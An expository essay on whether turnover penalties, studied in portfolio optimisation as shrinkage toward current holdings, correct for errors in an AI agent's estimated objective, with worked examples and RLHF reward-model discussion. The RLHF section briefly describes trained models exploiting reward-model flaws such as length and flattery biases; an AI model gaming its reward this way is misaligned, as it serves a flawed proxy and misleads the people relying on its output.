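# Does a turnover penalty shrink an AI agent's actions toward the status quo when its objective is uncertain?

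## Noisy estimates, shrinkage and agents with uncertain objectives

A turnover penalty is subtracted from a decision's estimated value and grows with the distance between the new position and the old one. In finance, the penalty often reflects real costs, because investors pay commissions and move prices against themselves when they trade. Investors who account for these costs in advance trade less and hold portfolios closer to what they already own. AI safety researchers have proposed a similar penalty for AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions toward a goal, to discourage them from altering more of their surroundings than the task requires.

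In finance, a turnover penalty can also act as a statistical correction. *A Robust Perspective on Transaction Costs in Portfolio Optimization* (Olivares-Nadal and DeMiguel, 2018) proves that a portfolio problem with trading costs is equivalent to three other problems, each designed to limit the damage from badly estimated returns. An AI agent's objective is also an estimate, because the agent acts on a model of what people want, and that model may be wrong. Does a penalty on the change an agent causes correct for those errors in the same way?

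The answer is not obvious, because the investor's problem is unusually well defined. Much of the error in an average of past returns is sampling noise, whose size a statistician can compute. Turnover is a sum of trades, and the current portfolio is recorded. An agent's objective, by contrast, can be wrong in the same direction every time or omit something important, and neither "amount of change" nor "the previous state" has an agreed meaning in an office or a code base.

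### Why optimisers favour overestimated assets

The standard model of portfolio choice goes back to Harry Markowitz's work of 1952. It reduces an investor's concerns to the expected return of a portfolio and its variance, the spread of returns around that expectation. Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, write the objective as

U = μ − (γ/2)σ²

where μ is the portfolio's expected return above the riskless rate, σ² is its variance, and γ is risk aversion, the price the investor puts on variance. With one risky asset, the best share of wealth to hold in it is μ/(γσ²), where μ and σ² now describe the asset. Take an asset with an expected excess return of 6% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, so a variance of 0.04, and an investor with γ = 3. The best holding is 0.06/0.12, or half of the investor's wealth.

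But investors don't know μ. They usually follow what Kan and Zhou call the plug-in rule, which puts the average of past returns into the formula as if it were the true value. With ten years of data, that average has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, which is more than the 6% they are trying to estimate. An investor would put three quarters of their wealth into the asset after observing an average of 9%, but only a quarter after observing 3%.

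Kan and Zhou showed that if the variances are known and only the means need estimating, the plug-in rule loses N/(2γT) on average relative to a perfectly informed investor, for N assets and T periods of data. In the example, that loss is equivalent to 1.67% a year of riskless return. The perfectly informed investor's holding is worth only 1.5% a year more than holding nothing, so acting on the estimate is worse on average than holding nothing. More generally, holding nothing is better on average whenever the squared Sharpe ratio (expected excess return over standard deviation, squared; here 0.09) is below N/T (here 0.1).

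Choosing among many assets makes the problem worse. Suppose ten assets all have a true expected return of 6%, and each estimate carries an independent error of the size above. The highest of the ten estimates will, on average, be nearly 16%. The optimisation does not distinguish estimation error from true return, so it gives the largest holding to the asset whose return is most overestimated. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, called this tendency to magnify input errors the method's major problem, and warned that unconstrained optimisation can do worse than weighting all assets equally. Optimisation also gives too much weight to assets whose standard deviations and correlations are underestimated, as the textbook chapter *Error Maximization* explains.

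Researchers have disputed how much this matters in practice. Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that the talk of "error maximization" was hype, based on two worked examples, one with eight country indices and one with four very different indices. Michaud replied that even in those examples the optimised portfolios did worse on average than equal weighting on new data. Results from Olivares-Nadal and DeMiguel give Michaud some support. On five sets of US stock data, they compared mean-variance portfolios with portfolios that minimise variance and ignore expected returns. When short sales were allowed and the optimisation ignored trading costs, the mean-variance portfolios had the lower Sharpe ratio in all five datasets, and a negative one in three. Some of that gap comes from trading costs, which the study deducted from the results. But the gap fits a central finding of the literature that *The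 Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) reviews: errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in covariances.

### Accepting bias to remove noise

*Grounding Investor Views* (2026) lists shrinkage estimators, resampling and robust optimisation among the standard responses to noisy estimates. Shrinkage moves a noisy estimate part of the way toward a chosen target. The shrinkage weight s is the fraction of that distance the estimate moves, so s = 0 leaves the estimate unchanged and s = 1 replaces it with the target.

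*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives the best-known illustration, using the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. Roberto Clemente was batting .400, against a group average of .265. Shrinkage moved his estimate about four fifths of the way to the group average, to .290. He went on to hit .346, so the raw figure was marginally closer. But shrinkage improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players, and the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01 (on a scale that gives every player roughly equal noise). A player batting .400 after 45 at-bats is usually a good hitter who has also been lucky, so his average is likely to be lower over the rest of the season.

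Statisticians describe the trade in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the systematic part of an estimator's error, the part that would remain after averaging over many repetitions; variance measures the random part. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The investor with ten years of data has an estimated best holding that is right on average, at 0.5, but has a variance of 0.278. Shrinking it toward zero gives the following:

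| Shrinkage weight s | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (act on the estimate) | 0 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 1.67% |
| 0.5 (halve the estimate) | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.132 | 0.79% |
| 1 (hold nothing) | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 1.50% |

Halving every estimate makes the investor too timid on average, but it still cuts the loss by more than half. Halving helps here because the true optimum is fairly close to zero compared with the noise.

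In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein showed that, for three or more quantities observed with equal normal noise, a shrinkage rule has a lower total expected squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023) describes the principle as deliberately accepting bias to improve performance across the group. The rule pulls the estimates toward a target, which can be any initial guess, but the gain depends heavily on how good the guess is. For 18 quantities with unit noise, the raw estimates have a total expected squared error of 18. The rule reduces this to 2 if the target is exactly right, but barely reduces it if the target is far off.

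The guarantee covers only the group's total expected error, and Efron and Morris note that the expected error for an individual quantity can rise several-fold. It also depends on a shrinkage weight computed from the data, so that the pull weakens when the observations lie far from the target, and it doesn't hold for a single quantity. It therefore doesn't apply to a turnover penalty with a fixed coefficient acting on one decision.

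### Agents that act on an estimated objective

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Designers can write the reward by hand or infer it from instructions, examples of good behaviour or people's feedback. In each case the agent optimises a reward model, which is an estimate of the true objective, what the designers or users want.

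Language models provide the clearest case of a reward model that is a statistical estimate. In the procedure Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. In one example, the prompt asks who the South African president is, and the preferred answer gives Cyril Ramaphosa with a reminder to check recent sources, while the other gives Jacob Zuma. In the standard model, each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). With a score gap of 1, people pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of the labels for such pairs are wrong. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Training then shifts the language model toward answers with high fitted scores.

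That last step applies the plug-in rule again, putting an estimate into the optimiser as though it were the truth. Liu and colleagues warn that the trained model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The common remedy is a KL penalty, which penalises the model for departing from the answer probabilities of an earlier, trusted version. They describe this penalty as a form of regularisation. Penalties that pull toward a reference point are therefore already part of ordinary AI training.

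The errors in a learned reward are more varied than the investor's. Some are sampling noise from a limited number of comparisons, and others are systematic. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious component, and gives an example in which training on such a reward lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive before training. Known spurious components include length and flattery (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, 2026). If most annotators are biased toward long answers, more comparisons from them only give a more precise estimate of that bias.

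A reward can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the reward into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should treat its environment regardless of the task. Designers find the task part comparatively easy to write, since the task is why they built the agent, but the environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so much of the environment part is a list of things to leave alone. Lindner and colleagues treat a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to that list. The penalty then supplies a missing part of the objective instead of correcting for noise, so it could be useful even if the agent's estimate of the task reward were perfect.

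The investor can calculate a standard error from the same returns that produced the average, but, as Hahami and colleagues point out, a reward model that outputs a single score provides no measure of its uncertainty. Training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree helps somewhat, but with five models the estimated variance is off by around 71%.

### One decision, read two ways

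A single quadratic decision is enough to put the investor and the agent side by side. Let x be the size of the decision, and let its estimated payoff be

θ̂x − ½hx²

θ̂ is the estimated gain per unit from the first small step, and the curvature h is the rate at which that gain falls as x grows. The estimated payoff peaks where its slope, θ̂ − hx, reaches zero, so the estimated optimum is θ̂/h. The true payoff has the same form with the true gain θ in place of θ̂, so its optimum is θ/h. Choosing x instead of θ/h lowers the true payoff by ½h(x − θ/h)², so doubling the mistake quadruples the loss.

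For an investor, x is the holding of one asset, θ̂ is its estimated excess return, and h is risk aversion times variance, so the plug-in rule is x = θ̂/h. For an agent, x is the extent of its intervention. Suppose an agent is tidying a shared archive, and x is the number of files it moves, in hundreds. If θ = 4 and h = 2, it is best to move 200 files, for a true payoff of 4. If the reward model puts θ̂ at 7, the agent moves 350 files, and the payoff is 12.25 according to the reward model but actually 1.75. If θ̂ were more than twice θ, the agent would do worse than if it had left the archive untouched.

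The example treats h as known, which understates the agent's errors more than the investor's. By Kan and Zhou's formula, estimating the variance from 120 months of returns inflates the average holding by under 3% with one asset, though by 29% with 25. The agent's reward model, however, may badly misestimate how quickly tidying stops being useful. The quadratic form also leaves out any consequences that the reward model omits.

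We now add a turnover penalty equal to β times some measure of the distance between x and the status quo x0, the position from which change is counted. Two claims about this penalty are easy to confuse.

One claim is that the penalty pulls the decision toward x0, which follows from algebra. Moving x past θ̂/h, away from x0, lowers the estimated payoff and raises the penalty, and so does moving it past x0 on the other side, so the chosen x must lie between x0 and θ̂/h. The argument doesn't use the true θ, so the pull exists whether the reward model is accurate, noisy or badly wrong.

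The other claim, that the pull improves results under the true objective, depends on θ. In the archive example, with x0 = 0 and a penalty that removes a fifth of the movement, the agent moves 280 files instead of 350 when θ̂ is 7, and the true payoff rises from 1.75 to 3.36. When θ̂ errs by the same amount in the other direction, at 1, the agent moves 40 files instead of 50 and the payoff drops from 1.75 to 1.44. If the two errors are equally likely, the penalty helps on average. If the reward model always undervalues tidying, the penalty only does harm. It also does harm on average if the errors are balanced but the archive is so disordered that the agent should move 2,000 files, because leaving a fifth of those files unmoved is a much bigger mistake than any the noise caused.

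The equivalence that Olivares-Nadal and DeMiguel proved is a mathematical result. For any level of trading cost, there is some range of errors in expected returns against which the resulting portfolio is a sensible precaution. The proof does not show that the actual errors fall in that range, and they claim only that including the cost "may help". When they built portfolios, they set the penalty by trying several strengths on held-out past returns and keeping the one that performed best, rather than relying on the trading cost investors really pay.

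## How a cost on trading pulls a portfolio toward current holdings

In the archive example, the penalty removed a fifth of the agent's movement. How much a penalty removes depends on its shape and on its coefficient β. The easiest shape to work with is quadratic: moving from x0 to x costs (β/2)(x − x0)², so moving twice as far costs four times as much. The decision-maker then maximises

θ̂x − ½hx² − (β/2)(x − x0)²

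At the maximum, the slope of this expression is zero:

θ̂ − hx − β(x − x0) = 0

The first two terms give the estimated gain from moving slightly further, and the third gives the extra penalty for doing so. Movement stops where the two are equal. Collecting the terms in x gives x = (θ̂ + βx0)/(h + β), which is the same as

x = (1 − s)θ̂/h + s·x0, with s = β/(h + β)

The penalised decision is a weighted average of the estimated optimum and the status quo, with the shrinkage weight s on the status quo.

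If h = 1, θ̂ = 8 and x0 = 0, the estimated optimum is 8. With β = 1, s is one half and the decision is 4, where a small further step would gain 4 per unit and add 4 per unit to the penalty. The decision falls to 2 when β = 3 and to 0.8 when β = 9. With β = 1 and a starting point of 6 instead of 0, the decision would be 7.

The value of s depends only on the ratio of β to h. In the archive example h was 2, so β = 0.5 removes a fifth of the movement. For the investor with risk aversion 3 and a return variance of 0.04, h is 0.12, so β = 0.12 removes half of the movement.

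The algebra is the same whether β stands for money paid to brokers or for a number that someone chose. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) notes that, for a trading system, a quadratic turnover penalty is mathematically indistinguishable from a higher transaction cost and differs from it only in interpretation. The cost is part of the market model, while the penalty is a rule about how the investor wants to behave.

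### Many assets at once

Multiplying out the penalty gives another way to read the result. Apart from a constant, the penalised objective equals

(θ̂ + βx0)x − ½(h + β)x²

This is an ordinary problem with no penalty, in which the curvature has gone up by β and the gain per unit has gone up by βx0. Hautsch and Voigt (2017), in *Large-Scale Portfolio Allocation Under Transaction Costs and Model Uncertainty*, proved the version for many assets. Let μ be the list of expected returns, Σ the covariance matrix (variances on the diagonal, covariances elsewhere), and ω the current portfolio, including any drift in its weights since the last trade. An investor who pays a quadratic cost then chooses the same portfolio as an investor who trades for free but uses

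Σ* = Σ + (β/γ)I and μ* = μ + βω

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The cost adds the same amount, β/γ, to every asset's variance and leaves the covariances alone. It also raises each asset's expected return in proportion to how much of it the investor already owns. With γ = 3 and β = 0.12, every variance rises by 0.04, and an asset that makes up 30% of the portfolio gets a bonus of 3.6 percentage points.

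The change to Σ makes the solution more stable, and the reason lies in the eigenvalues of Σ. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one combination of assets, and the combinations are uncorrelated with each other. For example, suppose two assets each have a standard deviation of 20% and their returns have a correlation of 0.95. One combination holds both assets equally and has an eigenvalue of 0.078. The other buys one asset and sells the other short, so most of the risk cancels and the eigenvalue is only 0.002. The optimiser divides the expected return on each combination by γ times its eigenvalue, so an error in the expected return of the long-short combination moves the portfolio 39 times as far as an equal error for the equally weighted one.

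Suppose both assets truly have an expected excess return of 6%. An investor with γ = 3 should put 26% of their wealth in each and leave the rest in cash. If the estimates come out at 7% and 5%, a gap that ten years of data would often produce by chance, the optimiser puts 192% of wealth into the first asset and shorts the second to the value of 141%. Starting from cash, a quadratic cost changes this as follows:

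| β | Pull on holding both | Pull on the long-short bet | Chosen holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 192% and −141% |
| 0.006 | 2.5% | 50% | 108% and −58% |
| 0.12 | 34% | 95% | 25% and 9% |

The percentages in the middle columns are values of s = β/(h + β), where h is now γ times the eigenvalue. Adding a constant to every eigenvalue barely changes the large ones but raises the small ones by a large factor, so the pull toward current holdings is strongest on the bets where a small error in expected return does the most damage. This is true even when the estimates are right.

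The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, called the condition number, falls from 39 to 20 and then to 2.8 in this example. Brodie, Daubechies and colleagues explain in *Sparse and stable Markowitz portfolios* (2007) that asset returns tend to be highly correlated, so the smallest eigenvalues can be tiny and the optimisation then amplifies noise. Hautsch and Voigt faced this problem on a large scale when they estimated a covariance matrix for 308 US stocks from 500 days of returns. A β of just one basis point (0.01%) steadied the result considerably.

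The effect resembles that of Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf's covariance estimators, which are widely used in finance. Their estimators draw the eigenvalues of Σ closer together, while a quadratic trading cost raises every eigenvalue by the same amount. Hautsch and Voigt found that the two methods coincide if the cost of trading each asset is tied to the eigenvalues of Σ in a particular way, but there is no reason to expect this of real trading costs. The trading cost also adds βω to expected returns, which Ledoit and Wolf's method leaves unchanged, and this addition makes the current portfolio the target of the shrinkage.

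### When trading costs rise with risk

So far, trading a volatile asset has cost the same as trading a stable one. Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen (2013), in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, explain why it might cost more. A dealer who takes the other side of a trade has to hold the position for a while before passing it on, and charges for the risk. The cost of a set of trades is then proportional to the variance of the position the dealer takes on, so Σ replaces the identity matrix in the penalty.

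The solution becomes simpler. Han (2019), in *How Much Should Portfolios Shrink?*, derives it for an investor who can hold or borrow cash freely:

new portfolio = γ/(γ + β) × optimal portfolio + β/(γ + β) × current portfolio

Every holding now moves the same fraction of the way toward its optimum, as in the one-asset formula. The new portfolio is therefore exactly a weighted average of the current and optimal portfolios, even when the portfolio weights have to add up to one.

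This simpler penalty no longer shrinks the fragile bets more than the others. Σ* is now (1 + β/γ)Σ, so all the eigenvalues grow in the same proportion and the condition number stays at 39. In the two-asset example, a cost strong enough to halve all movement leaves the investor with 96% in the first asset and −71% in the second. The fixed quadratic cost with β = 0.006 also halved the long-short bet, but it left the sensible part of the portfolio almost unchanged. Two penalties can therefore pull one bet equally far toward the status quo but have quite different effects on the rest of the portfolio.

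### Proportional costs and the no-trade region

Quadratic costs suit large orders, which push the price against the trader. For smaller trades, according to *Cost-aware Portfolios in a Large Universe of Assets* (2024), researchers generally assume that the cost is proportional to the amount traded. The penalty is then β|x − x0|, so even the first unit traded costs β, whereas under a quadratic penalty a small first step costs almost nothing.

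Increasing x is worthwhile only while the estimated gain from another step, θ̂ − hx, exceeds β, so upward movement stops at (θ̂ − β)/h. Similarly, downward movement stops at (θ̂ + β)/h. A decision-maker who starts between these two points does not move. This interval is called the no-trade region, and it extends β/h on either side of the estimated optimum.

Dybvig (2005), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Rebalancing with Transaction Costs*, obtained this interval for an investor with one risky asset and explained why it exists. Near the optimum, the loss from holding the wrong amount is quadratic in the size of the mistake, while the cost of correcting it is linear, so correcting a small enough mistake costs more than it gains. An investor who starts outside the interval trades only to its edge, because trading further would cost more than it gained. For the investor with h = 0.12 and a cost of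 0.5% of the amount traded, which Hautsch and Voigt regard as conservative for US stocks, the half-width is 0.005/0.12, or about 4 percentage points. If the estimated optimum is 50% of wealth, this investor leaves any holding between 46% and 54% unchanged, and buys only up to 46% when starting from cash.

Dybvig also considered a fixed charge, which is the same for a trade of any size. Once an investor has paid it, there is no reason to stop short of the optimum. The table compares the three shapes for an estimated optimum of 8 and h = 1:

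| Penalty | Decision from x0 = 0 | Decision from x0 = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, β = 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Proportional, β = 3 | 5 | 6 (no move) |
| Fixed charge of 3 | 8 | 6 (no move) |

A quadratic penalty shortens every move by the same fraction. A proportional penalty shortens moves by a fixed distance, here 3, so it cancels moves of 3 or less but shortens a move of 30 by only a tenth. A fixed charge blocks small moves and leaves large ones unchanged. If an overestimate sends the decision-maker far from x0, the quadratic penalty therefore shortens the move the most, while the fixed charge doesn't shorten it.

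A trading cost proportional to trade size has the same form as the penalty in the lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero, because it includes a coefficient only if doing so improves the fit by more than a threshold. Brodie and colleagues applied the same penalty to portfolio weights, which produced portfolios with few holdings. For an investor who already owns a portfolio, they suggested penalising changes in the weights instead, so that the investor changes a few positions and leaves the others exactly as they were.

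Hautsch and Voigt translated this penalty, too, into a modified covariance matrix, for the case where expected returns are zero. The modification raises the covariance between any two assets the investor is buying, which makes buying both less attractive, and lowers it between any two the investor is selling. But it depends on which assets the investor ends up trading, so the investor can't write it down before solving the problem, whereas the formula for the quadratic penalty requires only β, γ and the current holdings.

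The penalty greatly reduced trading in Hautsch and Voigt's main test, which used random selections of 250 stocks from 2007 to 2017. Strategies that ignored costs when choosing portfolios traded almost every day. Once the optimisation included a proportional cost of 0.5%, they traded on roughly 15% of days, with under 1% of the earlier turnover, and their Sharpe ratios after costs turned positive. The penalty can also stop nearly all movement, as it does in the one-asset formula whenever β exceeds the estimated gain from the first step. *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading* (2025) warns that penalties proportional to turnover often drive learned trading strategies toward near-static portfolios. It instead penalises turnover only outside a chosen band, so trading too little is penalised too.

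With several assets, the no-trade region again depends on which bets carry little risk. Dybvig showed that for two assets it is a parallelogram, stretched in the direction where too much of one asset offsets too little of the other. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, a cost of 0.5% gives a region that extends only 2 percentage points from the optimum if both holdings are too high or both are too low, but 83 points if one is too high and the other is too low by the same amount. Proportional costs and a fixed quadratic cost thus both restrain these long-short bets, because the objective is nearly flat in that direction and the estimated benefit of moving seldom covers the cost.

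Economists first found no-trade regions in models where the investor can trade at any moment. Without costs, the investor would rebalance after every price movement, so the model predicts an infinite volume of trade. Constantinides's *Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs* (1986) studied how proportional costs change this behaviour. Davis and Norman's *Portfolio Selection with Transaction Costs* (1990) then derived the optimal policy for an investor with a bank account and one stock. On a graph of money in the bank against money in the stock, the no-trade region is a wedge, and the investor trades only at its edges.

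These regions are wide even when costs are small. Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe (2012), in *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs*, report that the width grows with the cube root of the cost, so cutting the cost to an eighth only halves the width. In Dybvig's one-period model, the same cut would reduce the width to an eighth. The results differ because investors who can wait may see a later price movement bring the holding back toward the optimum for free. They also lose little by holding a slightly wrong portfolio while they wait. Small costs can therefore keep investors from trading for long periods, even when they have no doubts about the expected return.

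### The pull remains under perfect knowledge

Suppose the investor knows that θ = 8, with h = 1, x0 = 0 and β = 1 as before. The true optimum is 8, which is worth 32, but the penalised decision is still 4, which is worth 24. If the penalty is a real cost, 4 is the right choice, because moving to 8 would cost 32 and leave nothing, while moving to 4 costs 8 and leaves 16. If nobody pays the cost and β is just a number in the objective, the investor gives up a quarter of the available payoff to guard against error in θ, even though θ is already known.

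Hautsch and Voigt prove that as β grows without limit, the chosen portfolio approaches the current one, and the investor may never reach the efficient portfolio "despite her knowledge of the true return parameters". Adding a penalty would therefore reduce turnover even with perfect estimates, so the reduction doesn't show that the penalty has corrected anything.

The formula for s also responds to volatility in the wrong direction for a statistical correction. When markets become more volatile, average returns become noisier, so a shrinkage estimator should rely on them less. But volatility also raises h, so with a fixed β the pull toward current holdings weakens. If the standard deviation of the investor's asset doubles from 20% to 40%, the standard error of a ten-year average return doubles from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. Meanwhile, h rises from 0.12 to 0.48, and with β = 0.12 the shrinkage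 weight falls from 50% to 20%. If the cost scales with Σ, the weight stays at β/(γ + β) at any level of volatility.

Hautsch and Voigt raise this problem, noting that the fixed addition (β/γ)I matters relatively less when the covariance matrix Σ grows. They reply that the result only seems counterintuitive. They prove that if expected returns are zero and all variances and covariances are k times as large, the best portfolio is the one the investor would have chosen in calm markets with a trading cost of β/k. Holding the wrong portfolio is now k times as harmful, but trading costs the same as before, so the investor should trade further toward the portfolio with the lowest variance.

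The weaker pull makes sense for an investor who really pays β, because they need to reduce risk. But the lemma takes Σ as known and sets expected returns to zero, so it doesn't account for estimation error. An investor who relied on the penalty to guard against noisy averages would have to adjust β by hand. If volatility doubled, they would need to raise β fourfold, to 0.48, just to keep the pull at 50%.

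## When that pull corrects for estimation error

For a penalty to work as a statistical correction, its strength has to match two quantities: the noise in the estimated optimum, and the distance between the status quo and the true optimum. Suppose the estimated optimum θ̂/h equals the true optimum θ/h plus a random error that averages zero and has variance v, and let d be the distance from the true optimum to x0. With a quadratic penalty, the decision is a weighted average of the estimated optimum and x0. The error in the estimate therefore reaches the decision at only 1 − s of its full size, but the decision also misses the true optimum by s times d on average. A mistake costs ½h times its square, so

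expected loss = (h/2)[(1 − s)²v + s²d²]

Take h = 1 and v = 4, so that the estimated optimum is typically off by about 2. The expected losses are:

| Shrinkage weight s | Status quo 2 away from the true optimum | Status quo 6 away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 (no movement) | 2.00 | 18.00 |

At a distance of 2, acting on the estimate and staying put produce the same loss, and going halfway cuts it in half. At a distance of 6, going halfway produces two and a half times the loss of acting with no penalty.

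The loss is smallest where a small increase in s removes as much loss from noise as it adds from distance, which happens when (1 − s)v = sd². This gives

s = v/(v + d²), or equivalently β = hv/d²

A penalty beats no penalty as long as s is below 2v/(v + d²), twice the best weight. That limit is above zero whenever there is any noise, so a weak enough penalty helps even if the status quo is poor, though the gain is then small. At a distance of 6, the best weight lowers the loss only from 2 to 1.8. If d² is smaller than v, the limit exceeds 1, and even complete inaction beats acting on the estimate.

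In the archive example, the errors are 150 files in either direction and the true optimum is 200 files from the status quo. Measured in hundreds of files, v is 2.25 and d is 2, so the best weight is 0.36. Any weight below 0.72 helps, including the weight of one fifth used in that example. In the disordered archive, where the agent should have moved 2,000 files, only weights below about 0.01 help.

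For the investor with ten years of data who starts from cash, v is 0.278 and d is 0.5, so the best β is 0.133. If the same investor, with the same data, already held 40% of their wealth in the asset, d would be 0.1 and the best β would be 3.33, or 25 times as large.

With T years of returns, the variance of the average return is σ²/T, so the formula for the best coefficient simplifies to β = 1/(γTd²). Doubling the years of data halves the best β. If volatility doubles while the expected return stays at 6%, the true optimum falls from 50% of wealth to 12.5%, much closer to cash. The best β then rises sixteenfold, to 2.13, and the best shrinkage weight rises from 53% to 82%.

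A real trading cost follows none of these rules. Hautsch and Voigt treat it as set by the market's institutions, independent of the covariance matrix, so it could equal hv/d² only by coincidence.

### Trading costs do not replace shrinkage

In the quadratic case, investors who account for real trading costs still don't shrink enough to correct for estimation error. Suppose trading costs (c/2)(x − x0)². Including this cost multiplies the true optimum's distance from x0 by h/(h + c). The noise in the estimated optimum shrinks by the same factor, so the best additional shrinkage weight is still v/(v + d²).

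When h = 1, v = 4, d = 2 and c = 1, an investor who allows for the cost but ignores the noise moves halfway to the estimated optimum and, after costs, does no better on average than by staying put. Moving a quarter of the way instead produces an average gain of 0.5 after costs.

*Parameter uncertainty in multiperiod portfolio optimization with transaction costs* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion for an investor who trades over many periods at quadratic cost. In simulated and real data, portfolios that used explicit shrinkage and accounted for costs substantially outperformed portfolios that ignored uncertainty, costs or both. *Cost-aware Portfolios in a Large Universe of Assets* also treats estimation error separately from trading costs. It leaves the cost term unchanged and adds a second penalty that weakens as the number of observations grows. For proportional costs, its accuracy guarantees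 hold only if the costs are roughly no larger than the sampling error.

Proportional penalties have another weakness as a correction for estimation error. They shorten every long move by the same distance, which biases the decision without reducing its variance. With h = 1, v = 4 and a status quo 6 away from the true optimum, a proportional penalty of 1 raises the expected loss from 2 to about 2.5. A proportional penalty can help when many estimates fall inside or close to the no-trade region. At a distance of 2, with normally distributed errors, a penalty of 2 lowers the expected loss from 2 to 1.45.

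In practice nobody knows d, because knowing it would nearly amount to knowing the optimum. But the gap between the estimated optimum and the status quo can be observed, and its average square is v + d². The best weight is the share of that average that comes from noise, v/(v + d²). Someone who makes many similar decisions can estimate this share by averaging the squared gaps, which is essentially what the James–Stein rule does. A single decision gives only one gap, and if it is large, either the estimate or the status quo could be far from the optimum.

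### Worst cases, regressions and priors

Olivares-Nadal and DeMiguel proved equivalences that appear to offer a way around this problem, because they connect trading costs to methods designed for noisy estimates. Their theorem covers costs that grow with trade size raised to a power between 1 and 2. This range includes proportional costs, quadratic costs, and costs with a power of 1.5, which some researchers think best describes the price impact of large orders. For every such cost, the investor's problem has the same solution as a worst-case problem, a regression and a Bayesian problem.

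In the worst-case problem, the investor pays no trading costs but distrusts the estimated returns μ, and prepares for the least favourable returns m within some range around them. If w is the new portfolio and w0 the current one, the investor subtracts the following from the usual objective:

the largest value of (μ − m)·(w − w0)

This is the largest loss of expected return that the trade could cause if the true returns were m. With one asset and a range of ±δ around the estimate, it equals δ|x − x0|. The worst case after a purchase is a return δ below the estimate, and after a sale it is a return δ above it. An uncertainty of ±δ therefore has the same effect as a proportional trading cost of β = δ.

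The theorem guarantees that some range matches each cost, but that range may be far too wide or too narrow for the likely estimation error. Suppose an asset has a volatility of 20% a year, ten years of data and a trading cost of 0.5%. Whatever the horizon, the cost makes an investor behave as if the average return over that horizon could be wrong by 0.5 percentage points. For an investor who looks one month ahead, that is close to one standard error, which is a sensible precaution. For one who looks a year ahead, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the cost guards against less than a tenth of it. For one who looks a day ahead, the cost guards against an error 20 times the standard error.

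For a quadratic cost, the matching range also changes with the estimate. Its half-width is β|x − x0|, where x is the investor's final decision. With h = 1, β = 1 and x0 = 0, an estimate of 8 leads to a decision of 4, as if the estimate could be wrong by 4. An estimate of 2 leads to a decision of 1, as if it could be wrong by 1. The implied margin of error is half the estimate in both cases, regardless of how many observations the estimate is based on.

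The shape of the range has a better justification than its size. If costs are quadratic and rise with risk, as in Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen's model, the matching set of returns is an ellipsoid. Olivares-Nadal and DeMiguel point out that the statistical confidence region for average returns has the same shape, provided returns are independent and normally distributed. An equal proportional cost for every asset instead gives a box, which allows the same error for each asset even though a volatile asset's average return is harder to estimate.

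A more basic assumption is that the error multiplies only the trade, w − w0. Ordinary worst-case planning applies the doubt to the whole portfolio. Suppose an investor with h = 0.12 has 150% of their wealth in an asset with an estimated return of 6%, and thinks the estimate could be wrong by 2 points. Without any doubt, they would sell down to 50%. Under ordinary worst-case planning, they assume a return of 4% and sell down to 33%. Under the version that matches a trading cost, they assume the asset will return 8% after the sale, and so keep 67%. The same doubt therefore leads the investor to hold less of the risky asset if it applies to the whole portfolio, but more if it applies only to the trade. The proof contains no justification for applying it only to the trade.

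In *Robust Portfolio Rebalancing with Transaction Cost Penalty: An Empirical Analysis*, Serbin, Borkovec and Chigirinskiy (2011) compared a cost penalty with a standard worst-case method on a return-maximisation problem. The two had similar but not identical effects.

The regression version builds on a result that Mark Britten-Jones published in 1999. Regressing a constant on asset returns finds the portfolio whose past returns come closest to being the same positive number every month. Once rescaled, the coefficients are the portfolio with the best past trade-off between return and risk. Adding a trading cost turns this into a ridge regression (for quadratic costs) or a lasso (for proportional ones), except that the coefficients shrink toward current holdings instead of zero. Statisticians usually choose the strength of such penalties by testing them on held-out data, but the strength of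 a trading cost is already set. The regression also treats the estimated mean returns as correct, since it requires the portfolio to reach a certain estimated return. The equivalence holds only if that requirement equals the return of the portfolio that the trading cost would have produced.

In the Bayesian version, the investor starts with a belief about which portfolio is best, updates it on the data and picks the most probable portfolio. Quadratic costs correspond to an initial belief shaped like a bell curve centred on w0, and proportional costs to a more sharply peaked curve. With one asset and a bell-curve belief of variance τ², Bayes' rule puts a weight of v/(v + τ²) on the status quo, which is the best weight from before with τ² in place of d². A penalty coefficient of β is therefore right for someone who expects the current position to miss the optimum by about √(hv/β).

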